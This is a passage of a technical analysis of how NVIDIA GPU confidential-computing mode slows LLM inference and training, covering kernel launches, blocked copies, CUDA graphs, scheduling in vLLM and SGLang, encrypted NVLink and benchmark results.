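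Confidential mode also makes waiting for the GPU take longer, at least when the GPU has unfinished work. The extra time in the last two rows of the table differs by 22 microseconds. Asad and Grunseid found that synchronisation took about the same time with the mode off (1.62 microseconds) as with it on (1.67), but they timed it on its own. With no unfinished work, the GPU probably had no encrypted completion signal to send.

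### From launches to lost throughput

Suppose a decode step takes a time t with confidential mode off and needs n launches, and the mode adds a time c to each. If nothing hides the extra time, then:

added time per step = n × c

L = n × c ÷ (t + n × c)

For Qwen3.5-9B on one B200, Asad and Grunseid report 185 launches per step, 12 microseconds added per launch, and a normal step time of 4.51 milliseconds. The launches therefore add 185 × 12 = 2,220 microseconds, or 2.22 milliseconds, to each step. The overhead L is 2.22 ÷ (4.51 + 2.22), or 33%, which matches their measurement.

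This agreement proves nothing, because Asad and Grunseid calculated the 185 from the slowdown itself. They divided the measured 2.28 milliseconds by the extra time per launch and took the result to be the number of pieces into which vLLM splits its work, but they report no separate count of those pieces. The same calculation would have produced a matching number of launches for any slowdown, whatever its cause.

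Two of Asad and Grunseid's other tests use a known number of launches, and their results are mixed. The first ran a loop of eight kernels plus a ninth that picks the most likely token. Recording the loop as a single CUDA graph shortened it from 172.6 to 45.2 microseconds. If the graph replaced nine launches with one, each of the eight it saved had taken 15.9 microseconds, almost exactly the measured time for a launch in confidential mode. The second test ran the 181-launch program, where confidential mode lengthened a step from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds. That added 20.5 microseconds per launch, about two thirds more than the figure used in the formula. The formula therefore gives the right order of magnitude, but Asad and Grunseid overstate its accuracy when they write that it predicted the serving penalty "to the submission".

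The formula can also overstate the loss, because the processor can prepare one launch while the GPU is still running an earlier kernel, and that launch then causes no delay. Yang and colleagues found that each launch on the H100 took longer in confidential mode, but this hardly slowed programs with long kernels. Programs with many short kernels did slow down. The formula therefore fits best when a small model serves few requests. With larger batches, t grows and n stays about the same, so the overhead shrinks. Asad and Grunseid expect the loss for their 9-billion-parameter model to fall towards 15% at normal production batch sizes, but they did not measure it.

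Larger models need more GPUs, which makes each launch slower. If a launch in an eight-GPU group still takes 3.45 microseconds with confidential mode off, turning it on adds about 27.5 microseconds per launch. At that rate, 185 launches whose delay isn't hidden by other work would add 5.1 milliseconds to every step.

### What CUDA graphs save

The main remedy is to send fewer commands by replaying CUDA graphs. Asad and Grunseid ran their 181-launch program with and without one on a B200:

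| How the program ran | Mode off (µs per step) | Mode on (µs per step) | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager mode | 2,644 | 6,358 | 2.41× |
| Whole step in one CUDA graph | 2,500 | 2,589 | 1.04× |

With confidential mode off, the graph saved 5% of the time. With it on, the graph saved 59%.

Real models show the same pattern, though vLLM's slowdown does not fall to 1.04×. In eager mode, Qwen3.5-9B produced 246 tokens per second with confidential mode off and 127 with it on, a loss of 48%, compared with 33% when vLLM used graphs. Verma and Drean found that eager mode added 25 to 35 percentage points to vLLM's decode overhead. But eager mode itself slowed vLLM far more than confidential mode did. With confidential mode off, vLLM produced 1,772 tokens per second using graphs, seven times its rate in eager mode. This matters for evaluators because some interpretability tools force eager mode.

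Serving software can't always record a whole step. A graph replays the same kernels on the same memory addresses with the same array sizes, but the work in attention depends on the length of every conversation in the batch. According to Asad and Grunseid, vLLM therefore splits its graph at every attention layer and still sends many commands per step. They expect recording more of the step to remove most of the loss. Yin and Wang tried this with vLLM on a B300 and found that full recording was slightly slower than recording in pieces, so something other than launches must have been limiting their server's speed.

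SGLang can record the whole decode step, and it did so when Asad and Grunseid ran Nemotron-3-Super, a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, on one B200. The overhead of confidential mode was 2.8% with 16 concurrent requests, 2.4% with 32 and 1.7% with 64. Confidential mode added 0.33, 0.35 and 0.36 milliseconds per output token, which is nearly constant, as one would expect from a fixed delay per step. Asad and Grunseid attribute the remaining overhead to about 11 microseconds of encryption set-up, but that is only about a thirtieth of the increase in their table.

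Optimisations that help on ordinary servers can hurt performance in confidential mode. Park and Thans (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM Serving in Confidential GPUs*, tested PyTorch's compiler, which merges small kernels into larger ones. It sped up both vLLM and SGLang with confidential mode off, but with it on, the combination of fixed graphs and automatic tuning slowed SGLang down. The unreliable GPU timers in confidential mode might explain this. The common technique of splitting long prompts into chunks also increased the overhead, because each chunk needs another round of encrypted messages.

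### When reading one token stops the server

At the end of each decode step, the processor has to read back the tokens the GPU selected, so that it can send them to the users and detect when an answer is complete. Yin and Wang put the size of this readback at only about 512 bytes for 128 requests.

On an ordinary server, the readback adds almost no delay because it is asynchronous. The scheduler, the part of the serving software that sets the GPU's next task, requests the copy and, without waiting for it, prepares the next step while the GPU works on the current one. It can do this before it receives the latest tokens because the GPU can read them from its own memory. In the code documented in vLLM's *gpu model runner*, the server waits for the copy to finish only when it collects the output.

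In confidential mode, the copy function blocks, as it does for larger copies, and holds up the scheduler's thread. Verma and Drean point out that decrypting a few bytes is quick and that the harm comes from the timing of the wait. The GPU finishes its step and sits idle because the scheduler has not yet prepared the next one.

Asad and Grunseid measured the effect with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on one B200 with the released version 0.5.13 of SGLang:

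| Concurrent requests | Mode off (tokens/s) | Mode on (tokens/s) | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,828 | 2,513 | 34.4% |
| 32 | 6,931 | 4,534 | 34.6% |
| 64 | 11,137 | 6,805 | 38.9% |

With 64 requests, GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57% and power from 687 to 543 watts, which is consistent with the GPU waiting rather than encrypting. The time per output token rose from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds.

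Unlike the loss from a fixed delay per launch, this loss did not shrink as the batch grew. The processor takes longer to prepare the next step when there are more requests, and in this case the server can no longer do that work while the GPU is computing. The Nemotron test avoided the problem because that model's design forces SGLang to prepare each step only after the previous one ends, whether confidential mode is on or off. Asad and Grunseid compare the two results as 2% against 35 to 39%, which exaggerates the contrast because Nemotron's steps are also much longer. The difference is still large in absolute terms. With 64 requests, confidential mode added 0.36 milliseconds per token for Nemotron and 2.8 milliseconds for Qwen3-8B.

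The remedy is to move the readback to a separate worker thread, so that the copy blocks the worker while the scheduler prepares the next step. In Asad and Grunseid's single-GPU test, adapted software with this change cut the time per output token in confidential mode from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as with the mode off.

With the adapted SGLang, Qwen2.5-72B lost under 1% on prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 256. Across ten other combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the largest was 6.5%, for prompts of 4,096 tokens and answers of 1,024. A 72-billion-parameter model has longer steps than an 8-billion-parameter one, so it would have lost less even without the fix. The drop from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds is therefore better evidence than the comparison between the two models that the worker thread works.

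### Asynchronous scheduling in vLLM

vLLM also prepares the next step while the GPU is busy, and calls this asynchronous scheduling. It is on by default. Yin and Wang tested what happens when an operator turns it off, using Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, on a B300 with 128 concurrent requests. They repeated the comparison on an H200:

| GPU | Scheduling | Mode off (tokens/s) | Mode on (tokens/s) | Overhead |
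|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | Asynchronous | 4,522 | 3,550 | 21.5% |
| B300 | Synchronous | 4,153 | 4,104 | 1.2% |
| H200 | Asynchronous | 3,497 | 3,106 | 11.2% |
| H200 | Synchronous | 3,174 | 3,133 | 1.3% |

With confidential mode off, asynchronous scheduling made both the H200 and the B300 about 10% faster. With confidential mode on, it made no difference on the H200, and the B300 ran 16% faster without it. Yin and Wang explain that the server still spends time coordinating overlapping copies, although the copies can no longer overlap.

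The full slowdown is larger than the 1.2% measured with all else equal, because an operator who doesn't need confidential mode would keep asynchronous scheduling on and get 4,522 tokens per second. The best confidential setting in the table is 9% slower than that. Turning asynchronous scheduling off in confidential mode closes 57% of the gap between 3,550 and 4,522. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the same change raised throughput from 3,981 to 4,296, compared with 5,282 with confidential mode off, closing only 24% of the gap.

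The evidence that asynchronous scheduling reduces throughput on the B300, rather than just failing to help, is weaker than the table suggests. In a later set of runs with 128 requests, turning it off raised throughput by only 6%, from 3,629 to 3,856 tokens per second. With 512 requests, the two settings tied. Each of these results comes from a single run. Turning the feature off in confidential mode with unadapted vLLM would be safe, since doing so never reduced throughput by more than a fraction of a percent in these tests, but the gain could be anywhere from nothing to 16%.

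Yin and Wang also wrote a worker-thread fix for vLLM, of about 30 lines. They write that it closes up to 92% of the gap, and Phala's research page likewise promises a recovery of "up to 92% of lost performance". Their measurements on the B300 do not support this:

| Concurrent requests | Mode on, asynchronous | Mode on, worker thread | Mode off, asynchronous | Share of unprotected speed | Share of gap closed |
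|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,629 | 3,942 | 4,653 | 85% | 31% |
| 512 | 5,026 | 5,518 | 6,020 | 92% | 49% |

With 512 requests, the worker thread raised vLLM from 83% to 92% of its speed without confidential mode, recovering about half of the lost speed. This result also comes from a single run. On the H200, the same approach produced a gain of 6 to 7%.

It is not clear why a worker thread removed nearly all the loss in SGLang but only half in vLLM. Yin and Wang attribute the other half to confidential mode preventing overlap on the GPU itself. The adapted SGLang also included other changes, such as reliable timing for automatic tuning, so the two tests do not isolate the thread's effect.

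### Launches or copies?

Yin and Wang attribute vLLM's slowdown to small copies rather than kernel launches, which contradicts Asad and Grunseid. In their profile, almost all of the lost time came from allocating a small piece of pinned memory and copying it to the GPU. vLLM did this six times per step, and confidential mode raised the average time from 32 to 1,389 microseconds. They rule out launches because eager mode slowed their test equally with confidential mode on and off.

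That last result is hard to accept as a general rule, since two other teams timed launches directly and found them several times slower. The profile doesn't settle the question either, because the time it records the processor spending inside each copy includes any wait for the GPU or for other copies.

The scheduling test is more informative. With asynchronous scheduling off, vLLM ran the same model with about the same number of launches, yet confidential mode added only 0.36 milliseconds to a step of 26.56 milliseconds. At Verma and Drean's per-launch delay for the B300, 185 launches would have added 3.4 milliseconds if GPU work hid none of the delay. Either vLLM sent far fewer than 185 commands or the GPU was busy long enough to hide the delay. The blocked copies therefore caused most of the loss in this run.

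Asad and Grunseid's run of Qwen3.5-9B also used unadapted vLLM, so some of the 2.28 milliseconds they assign to 185 launches could be time the scheduler spent blocked. Launches should matter more in that run than in Yin and Wang's test, because a step of 4.5 milliseconds leaves less time to overlap them with other work. Counting the launches, or repeating the run with asynchronous scheduling off, would show how much launches and blocking each contribute.

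The 0.36 milliseconds is also very close to the 0.33 to 0.36 milliseconds that confidential mode added for Nemotron on a different GPU with different serving software. About a third of a millisecond per step is a reasonable estimate of the overhead that remains on one GPU when the software uses CUDA graphs and does not try to overlap its steps. Both sets of measurements come from single runs, so they could agree by chance.

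### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small draft model, or an extra part of the main model, propose several tokens, which the main model then checks in one pass. The server keeps the tokens that pass and discards the rest. This saves work on the GPU but adds exchanges with the processor. Each round requires additional launches for the draft, and the processor usually needs the number of accepted tokens before it can plan the next round.

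Verma and Drean found that speculative decoding raised the overhead on a single Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%. If these are increases in time per token, as in most of their results, the throughput loss rose from 17–21% to 41%. Yin and Wang report a similar range for GLM-4.7-Flash, a model with built-in speculative decoding, on one B300. Confidential mode slowed it by a factor of 1.30 to 2.42 depending on concurrency, a throughput loss of 23–59%, and the slowdown was greatest with one request at a time.

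Speculative decoding can still make an evaluation faster in confidential mode, despite the higher overhead. On Verma and Drean's figures, read the same way, it does so if it makes the unprotected server more than about 1.4 times as fast (1.70 ÷ 1.21). Below that, the extra exchanges take more time than the guesses save. The break-even point will differ between models, so it is worth timing the model in confidential mode with and without speculative decoding.

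Newer software may narrow the loss. LMSYS (2026), the organisation behind SGLang, describes a redesigned version of speculative decoding that prepares the next round while the GPU is still working, and that SGLang now uses by default. The developers also removed some of the points where the processor waited for data from the GPU. Fewer waits should help in confidential mode, but the design depends on overlapping work, which a blocked copy prevents. LMSYS describes gains on ordinary servers, so its results don't show which effect is stronger in confidential mode.

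### Which fixes have reached released software

In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the worker thread was not yet standard in released serving software. Adoption since then has been uneven.

For SGLang, NVIDIA engineers wrote a set of changes that includes the worker thread. NVIDIA's benchmark ran SGLang 0.5.12 with two proposed code changes added, number 28251 for SGLang and number 3638 for FlashInfer, a library of GPU kernels. Version 0.5.13, which lost 34 to 39% in the test of Qwen3-8B, evidently lacked the fix. By August, the container in NVIDIA's *SGLang Release 26.08* included SGLang 0.5.17 and FlashInfer 0.6.17. A newer version may not include both changes, so an evaluator should look for them in the code or run a short test with confidential computing on and off.

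TensorRT-LLM is further along. The notes for *TensorRT-LLM v1.3.0rc7*, a release candidate from March 2026, list a worker thread for two forms of speculative decoding. Verma and Drean cite the same code change for the switch from pinned to ordinary memory, so that change probably did both. Version 1.3.0 was still a pre-release in August, when NVIDIA published *TensorRT-LLM v1.3.0rc24* with known faults, including crashes in some combinations of compilation and CUDA graphs. NVIDIA nevertheless ships these release candidates in its own products. *Dynamo v1.3.0*, its package for running model servers, came with the nineteenth candidate in July.

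The available fixes for vLLM come from the hosting firms. Yin and Wang published their worker-thread patch, and Verma and Drean describe preliminary work that cut the overhead for Google's Gemma model by 40% in some experiments. Neither is part of a vLLM release. Turning off asynchronous scheduling requires only a different setting at startup, so it is the easiest improvement for an evaluator who has to use vLLM unmodified.

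## Encrypted links between GPUs in one server

GPUs that share a model have to exchange data while it runs, and they do so over NVLink, bypassing the CPU and the bounce buffer. Hopper GPUs send this data unencrypted even in confidential mode, while Blackwell GPUs encrypt everything they send each other. How much the encryption slows a model depends largely on how engineers divide the model among the GPUs, because that determines how often the GPUs exchange data and how long they wait for it.

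### What the GPUs exchange

Under tensor parallelism, each GPU's partial result is an array of numbers, and an all-reduce adds up the arrays. This normally happens twice per layer, once after the attention block and once after the feed-forward block.

A common way to do this is the ring all-reduce, which Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, explain with three GPUs. Suppose each GPU starts with three numbers. At every step, each GPU sends one number to the next GPU in the ring, and GPU 2 sends to GPU 0:

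| | GPU 0 | GPU 1 | GPU 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 |
| After step 1 | 1, 2, 12 | 5, 5, 6 | 7, 13, 9 |
| After step 2 | 1, 15, 12 | 5, 5, 18 | 12, 13, 9 |
| After step 3 | 12, 15, 12 | 5, 15, 18 | 12, 13, 18 |
| After step 4 | 12, 15, 18 | 12, 15, 18 | 12, 15, 18 |

In the first two steps, the receiver adds the incoming number to its own. GPU 0 sends its 1 to GPU 1, which adds it to 4 and gets 5. GPU 1 sends the 5 to GPU 2, which adds it to 7 and gets the complete first sum, 12. By then each GPU has one finished sum. In the last two steps, the GPUs copy the finished sums around the ring.

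With n GPUs, the ring takes 2(n − 1) steps, so four GPUs need 6 steps and eight need 14. At each step, every GPU sends 1/n of its array. If the links are encrypted, each GPU must also encrypt one message and decrypt another at every step, for a total of 12 operations per GPU in a group of four and 28 in a group of eight.

The size of the arrays depends on how many tokens the model processes at once. For example, a model might pass 8,192 two-byte numbers, or 16 KB, per token from layer to layer. When it decodes 32 requests at once, each all-reduce covers 512 KB, and most of the time goes into starting and coordinating the exchange. Link bandwidth matters much more when the model reads a 4,096-token prompt, because each all-reduce then covers 64 MB.

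Expert parallelism uses an all-to-all exchange, in which every GPU sends tokens to every other GPU and later gets the results back. Pipeline parallelism needs only one transfer at each handover. With data parallelism, complete copies of a model don't need to exchange anything during inference, but in training they have to all-reduce their gradients, the corrections each copy has calculated for the weights.

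### Private links on Hopper, encrypted links on Blackwell

NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted on Hopper for speed, according to a company presentation that Gu and colleagues cite. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, lists some obstacles to tapping the links. NVLink is proprietary, so an analyser for it may be hard to obtain. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, and the tap might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice.

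Protected PCIe also limits the choice of hardware and software. An evaluator whose model needs two H200s has to pay for all eight in the server. The *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list NVIDIA's own NCCL as the only supported library for communication between GPUs in this mode. Serving software often has its own, faster all-reduce, in which one process opens another's GPU memory directly, but NVIDIA lists the functions usually used for this as unsupported under Protected PCIe. They do work on Blackwell, where Asad and Grunseid ran SGLang's own all-reduce on eight B200s in confidential mode.

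Blackwell's NVLink has encryption hardware that works at or near the link's full speed, according to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. The switches between the GPUs handle only encrypted data, so several customers can share them.

Yin and Wang measured 510 GB/s between two B300s in one confidential virtual machine, about 45 times what a single program gets over the encrypted PCIe path. They did not repeat the test with confidential mode off, so the figure cannot be used to calculate overhead, and a fault in the host's software kept them from testing all eight GPUs together. They also found that when NVLink is disabled, NCCL falls back to an ordinary network connection at about 10 MB/s. At that rate, a single 64 MB all-reduce would take several seconds. If several GPUs show an extreme slowdown, a useful first step is to check that NVLink is active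 inside the virtual machine.

### Bandwidth and latency

The most detailed measurements of the encrypted links come from Asad and Grunseid, who tested four B200s:

| Test | Mode off | Mode on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read by copy engine | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | −12% |
| Write by copy engine | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | −11% |
| Read by compute cores | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | −18% |
| Write by compute cores | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | −18% |
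| All-reduce with NCCL | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −16% |
| All-to-all with NCCL | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −13% |
| Short write to another GPU | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | 3.9 times as long |

The first four rows are probably totals for the twelve sender–receiver pairs among four GPUs. If so, copy-engine reads average about 760 GB/s per pair with the mode off and 670 GB/s with it on.

Asad and Grunseid give the loss for both NCCL operations as 10%, but their own rates work out to losses of 16% and 13%. They conclude from the 10% figure that NCCL hides part of the encryption overhead by overlapping transfers, but the corrected figures give little evidence of this. NCCL's all-reduce normally runs on the compute cores, which have to do the additions, and its 16% loss is close to the 18% loss for plain copies by those cores.

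Verma and Drean compared eight B300s with eight H200s. For large transfers, the B300s kept 89% of their normal bandwidth, in line with the B200 results, and the H200s kept 94%. The H200s don't encrypt NVLink, so up to half of the loss on Blackwell may have a cause other than encryption.

The results for small messages are stronger evidence that encryption is not the main cause. For messages of up to 1 MB, confidential mode added 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange on the B300s and 9 to 13 on the H200s. Short writes on the B200 took 10.8 microseconds longer, which is in the same range. If encrypting the data caused most of this delay, the H200s should not have shown it. Verma and Drean suspect that the delay comes from a fixed amount of bookkeeping in the GPU's secure firmware each time it dispatches an operation involving another GPU. They cannot check this because the firmware is closed,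 and they expect the delay to be hard to remove in software.

Serving results for MiniMax-M2.7 suggest that encrypting the links between GPUs adds little delay. With one request at a time on eight B200s, an adapted version of SGLang produced 172.7 tokens per second with confidential mode off, or one every 5.8 milliseconds. If the model has about 60 layers, it performs about 120 all-reduces per token, so a delay of 10 microseconds on each would add 1.2 milliseconds per token and cut throughput by 17%. In Asad and Grunseid's test, the server was 2% faster with confidential mode on, which is within the noise.

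That server used CUDA graphs, so the delay probably comes from launching each exchange, and replaying a graph probably avoids most of it. The 10.8 microseconds are also close to the 12 that confidential mode adds to a kernel launch on a single B200. The match may be a coincidence, because the short writes ran on four GPUs, and a launch takes about twice as long in a group of eight as on one. If launching does cause the delay, an estimate that includes both launches and exchanges would count it twice. Timing all-reduces of 512 KB inside and outside a CUDA graph would show whether launching is the cause.

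### Why Blackwell can't add in the switch

NVIDIA's newer switches can do arithmetic, a feature called NVLink SHARP that programs use through CUDA's multicast functions. In an ordinary ring of eight GPUs, each GPU sends 1.75 times the size of its array and does the adding itself. With NVLink SHARP, each GPU sends its array once, the switch adds the arrays, and every GPU receives the sum. This saves bandwidth and frees the GPUs' compute cores for other work.

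A switch can add numbers only if it can read them, because adding encrypted numbers without decrypting them would take a very different and much slower kind of cryptography. On Blackwell, the switches are outside the protected area and receive only encrypted data, so confidential mode turns multicast off. NCCL instead uses rings or trees in which the GPUs do all the additions. Expert parallelism loses little, because an all-to-all delivers different data to each GPU, with no common sum for the switch to calculate.

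Verma and Drean write that Hopper keeps multicast because its switches are inside the protected area, and they give this as one reason why Blackwell slows down more. However, NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* lists the multicast functions as unsupported in Hopper's Protected PCIe mode too. The guide dates from late 2025, so a later driver may have changed this, but multicast is a doubtful explanation for the gap between the generations. The slower kernel launches on groups of Blackwell GPUs are a better-documented explanation.

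The slowdown can extend beyond the all-reduce. FlashInfer has a kernel that merges the all-reduce with the normalisation that follows it, and the standard version needs multicast for its workspace. Without multicast, SGLang ran the two operations separately, which was slower. NVIDIA's engineers rewrote the kernel to use ordinary shared GPU memory, in the same proposed change to SGLang that includes the worker thread. Verma and Drean recommend rewriting other kernels the same way, because software may disable an entire kernel even if only a small part of it uses multicast.

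No published test isolates the slowdown from losing multicast. In Asad and Grunseid's test, all-reduce lost three percentage points more than all-to-all, which can't use the switch's arithmetic. Either losing multicast had little effect in that test, or NCCL wasn't using multicast even with confidential mode off. NVIDIA's B300 benchmark is similarly ambiguous because its baseline ran without SGLang's option for symmetric memory, which sets up matching buffers on all the GPUs. According to NVIDIA's description of NCCL 2.28, kernels that use the library's new multicast functions need such buffers. An operator who doesn't need confidential mode could turn the option on and might get a faster server than NVIDIA's baseline, in which case the benchmark understates the overhead.

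### How the split changes the overhead

Asad and Grunseid ran two large mixture-of-experts models on an adapted version of SGLang, with 32 concurrent requests and 256-token answers. MiniMax-M2.7 ran on four B200s, with each attention layer split across two GPUs. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, which uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token, ran on eight B200s without tensor parallelism. Each GPU handled attention for its own share of the requests, and the experts were spread across all eight.

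The table also gives the time that confidential mode added to a full batch. A batch of 32 answers of 256 tokens each contains 8,192 tokens, and dividing that by the measured throughput gives the time in each mode.

| Prompt length (tokens) | MiniMax overhead | MiniMax added time | Qwen overhead | Qwen added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4k | 9.0% | 0.7 s | 11.1% | 1.2 s |
| 8k | 12.6% | 1.3 s | 8.3% | 1.1 s |
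| 16k | 11.4% | 1.5 s | 2.2% | 0.5 s |
| 32k | 14.5% | 3.1 s | 1.8% | 0.8 s |

Asad and Grunseid attribute the opposite trends to the all-reduce in attention. MiniMax has to sum more data over encrypted links when prompts are longer. Qwen's attention needs no such sum, and the remaining overhead is roughly fixed, so it shrinks as a share of a longer run. The percentages alone are weak evidence for this explanation, because the two runs differ in model, number format and number of GPUs as well as in the split. The added times are better evidence. When the prompts grew eightfold, MiniMax's added time quadrupled, while Qwen's did not grow, even though eight times as many tokens had to be sent to their experts and back.

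The high figures for MiniMax are partly due to the test settings. Asad and Grunseid turned off SGLang's overlapping of steps for this comparison, and the answers were only 256 tokens long, so the slower prefill took up a larger share of the total time. The same model showed no measurable slowdown on 32k-token prompts in a single run with default settings, 2,048-token answers and eight-way tensor parallelism.

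The paper also states that pipeline, expert and data parallelism lose "essentially nothing" in confidential mode, but its Qwen run with expert and data parallelism lost 11% at the shortest prompt length. Pipeline parallelism should lose little because it needs the fewest exchanges between GPUs, but the paper did not test it.

### Four GPUs or eight

Splitting tensors over fewer GPUs reduces the overhead. In the repeated test with 32 requests, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 2.8% and 3.6% on eight B200s, but only 1.5% when split over four. That figure is also a median of five runs in each mode, so the difference is probably real, though small. Asad and Grunseid attribute the lower overhead to less encrypted traffic. In a ring all-reduce, the data that each GPU sends would fall only from 1.75 to 1.5 times the size of the array, while the number of steps would fall from 14 to 6. SGLang's own all-reduce works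 differently, but each GPU still has fewer partners to wait for in a smaller group.

GPU utilisation was higher in confidential mode wherever throughput was lower, which the researchers took to mean that the GPUs were busy encrypting. But utilisation also counts time when a kernel is running but waiting for data from another GPU, so such waiting could also explain the increase. The higher utilisation does show that the remaining loss occurs during communication rather than while the GPU waits for its next command from the processor.

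For an evaluator, how the model is split across GPUs affects throughput far more than encryption does. Four B200s delivered 2,420 tokens per second in confidential mode, so two copies of the model on one server could serve 64 requests at about 4,840. A single copy on all eight GPUs delivered 3,943 with 64 requests. Two copies would therefore be about 23% faster, while splitting each copy across four GPUs instead of eight reduces the encryption overhead by only one or two percentage points. Each copy and its KV cache must fit on four GPUs.

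With unadapted software, the overhead is much larger at both widths. Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI with about a trillion parameters, on B300s with vLLM:

| Concurrent requests | Overhead on four GPUs | Overhead on eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 54% |
| 4 | 36% | 57% |
| 128 | 27% | 32% |

They attribute this to more exchanges between more GPUs. Part of the gap arises because eight GPUs finish a step sooner than four, so the same delay takes up a larger share of the step. With one request, an identical delay would explain the whole gap if eight GPUs were normally 1.7 times as fast as four. With four requests, they would have to be 2.4 times as fast. Doubling the number of GPUs normally at most doubles the speed, so in that case the wider split must also have added some delay. Most of the overhead in this table probably comes from the slow launches and blocked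 copies that affect vLLM in any case.

### The emulated training study

Some evaluations include training, for example when a tester fine-tunes a model to see whether a suppressed ability comes back. The most alarming figure for training in confidential mode is a 41.6-fold slowdown, which Lee and colleagues at the University of Southern California reported for GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, on four GPUs. They did not measure it on encrypted links.

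NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for training on several GPUs in one confidential virtual machine, so the researchers wrote CUDA kernels that encrypt, decrypt and authenticate data on the GPU's compute cores. They ran these kernels at each step of every ring all-reduce. Each GPU had a full copy of the model. PyTorch, the training software, collects gradients in buckets and starts an all-reduce whenever a bucket is full, so communication normally overlaps with the remaining arithmetic. GPT-2-XL needed 142 all-reduces per training step, which on four GPUs meant 142 × 12 = 1,704 rounds of encryption or decryption. The model was also so large that each GPU could process only one example at a time, which left little arithmetic to overlap with the communication.

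The slowdown grew with the number of GPUs. With two GPUs, it ranged from 1.97 times for a small image model to 16.8 times for GPT-2-Large. The average over six models was 8.7 times with four GPUs and 16 times with eight. With eight, the slowdown for GPT-2-XL was 81.8 times.

They checked their emulation against a real H100 in confidential mode, and training times for the language models agreed to within 1.3% on average. But that test used a single GPU, so it covered only the traffic between processor and GPU, not the speed of their kernels relative to encryption hardware in NVLink. The kernels were evidently far slower than such hardware, because most of the encryption time for a 44 MB bucket must have been a fixed delay in the emulation. When they raised the bucket size in a tuning experiment, the average all-reduce grew from 44 MB to 430 MB, but its encryption time rose by only 60%. The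 number of transfers fell from 145 to 9, and the slowdown on four GPUs fell from 41.6 to 3.0.

In a rough calculation based on the hardware measurements, if real encrypted links add 15 microseconds to each of the six steps in each of the 142 all-reduces, they add 13 milliseconds to each training step. The models in the study took at least 200 milliseconds per step without encryption, so a 41.6-fold slowdown adds at least 8 seconds, about 600 times as much. The lower bandwidth of encrypted links would add to the 13 milliseconds, but communication that wasn't hidden took at most 2.6% of GPT-2-XL's normal step.

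The study is still useful for identifying designs that send many messages, but not for predicting how long training takes on a Blackwell server. In the same emulation, a method that divides the weights among the GPUs and needs only five exchanges per step lengthened training on two GPUs by 21%.

### Training on real hardware

Two teams have since measured training on servers with eight GPUs. Asad and Grunseid report step times, which the table converts into lost throughput:

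| Training run | GPUs | NVLink encrypted | Overhead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41-billion-parameter dense model, bf16 | B200 | Yes | 12% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Same model, FP8 | B200 | Yes | 19% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 43-billion-parameter mixture of experts | B200 | Yes | 10% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | B300 | Yes | 21% | Verma and Drean |
| Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | B300 | Yes | 30% | Verma and Drean |
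| Gemma 4 31B, all weights | H200 | No | 18% | Verma and Drean |
| Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | H200 | No | 32% | Verma and Drean |

Asad and Grunseid's paper gives the first three as increases in step time of 13%, 24% and 11%. Its summary of "10 to 13%" for training leaves out the FP8 run.

Verma and Drean's results make it hard to believe the claim that encrypted communication between the GPUs generally causes the whole slowdown, because the H200s, which didn't encrypt NVLink, slowed about as much as the B300s. LoRA freezes the model's weights and trains only a small set of added ones, so it produces far fewer gradients to exchange. If encrypting gradients were the main problem, LoRA should have slowed less than full training, but it slowed considerably more. That fits better with Verma and Drean's explanation that a LoRA step needs almost as many launches and other small operations as a full training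 step, with less arithmetic to hide the time they take.

The FP8 result has a similar problem. FP8 stores numbers in one byte instead of the two that bf16 uses, which should speed up the arithmetic. But with confidential mode off, the FP8 step took 14.5 seconds and the bf16 step 13.95, which doesn't fit Asad and Grunseid's argument that communication takes up a larger share of a shorter FP8 step. The cause may instead be the fixed delay on each of the extra small operations that FP8 training needs to keep its numbers in range. Asad and Grunseid's advice to prefer bf16 in confidential mode holds either way, since bf16 was faster for this model in both modes.

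The two teams used different models and training software, and Verma and Drean give no step times, so it is unclear why their full training runs slowed more. Any fixed delay would be a smaller share of the total time in steps as long as 14 seconds. For fine-tuning as part of an evaluation, the measured overheads of 10 to 32% mean 1.11 to 1.48 times as many GPU-hours. LoRA, the cheaper method that many testers would choose, is at the upper end of that range.

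## Batch size, text length and model size

A serving benchmark sends requests to a complete server and counts the tokens that come back, so its result includes the combined effect of slow launches, blocked copies and delayed exchanges between GPUs. For models that stay in GPU memory, the main benchmarks measured overheads from 0% to 59%. Much of this disagreement disappears when the results are grouped by software and load.

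### Hopper in 2024 and 2025

In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested three models on one H100 and one H200 with vLLM 0.5.4. The server handled one request at a time in some runs and as many as it could in others. The added time per token in the table is calculated from their single-request speeds.

| GPU | Model | Overhead, one request | Added time per token | Overhead, full load |
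|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0.56 ms | 3.2% |
| H100 | Phi-3 14B | 4.6% | 0.69 ms | 2.3% |
| H100 | Llama 3.1 70B, 4-bit | −0.1% | None measurable | −0.4% |
| H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8% | 0.73 ms | 7.5% |
| H200 | Phi-3 14B | 6.2% | 0.91 ms | 7.4% |
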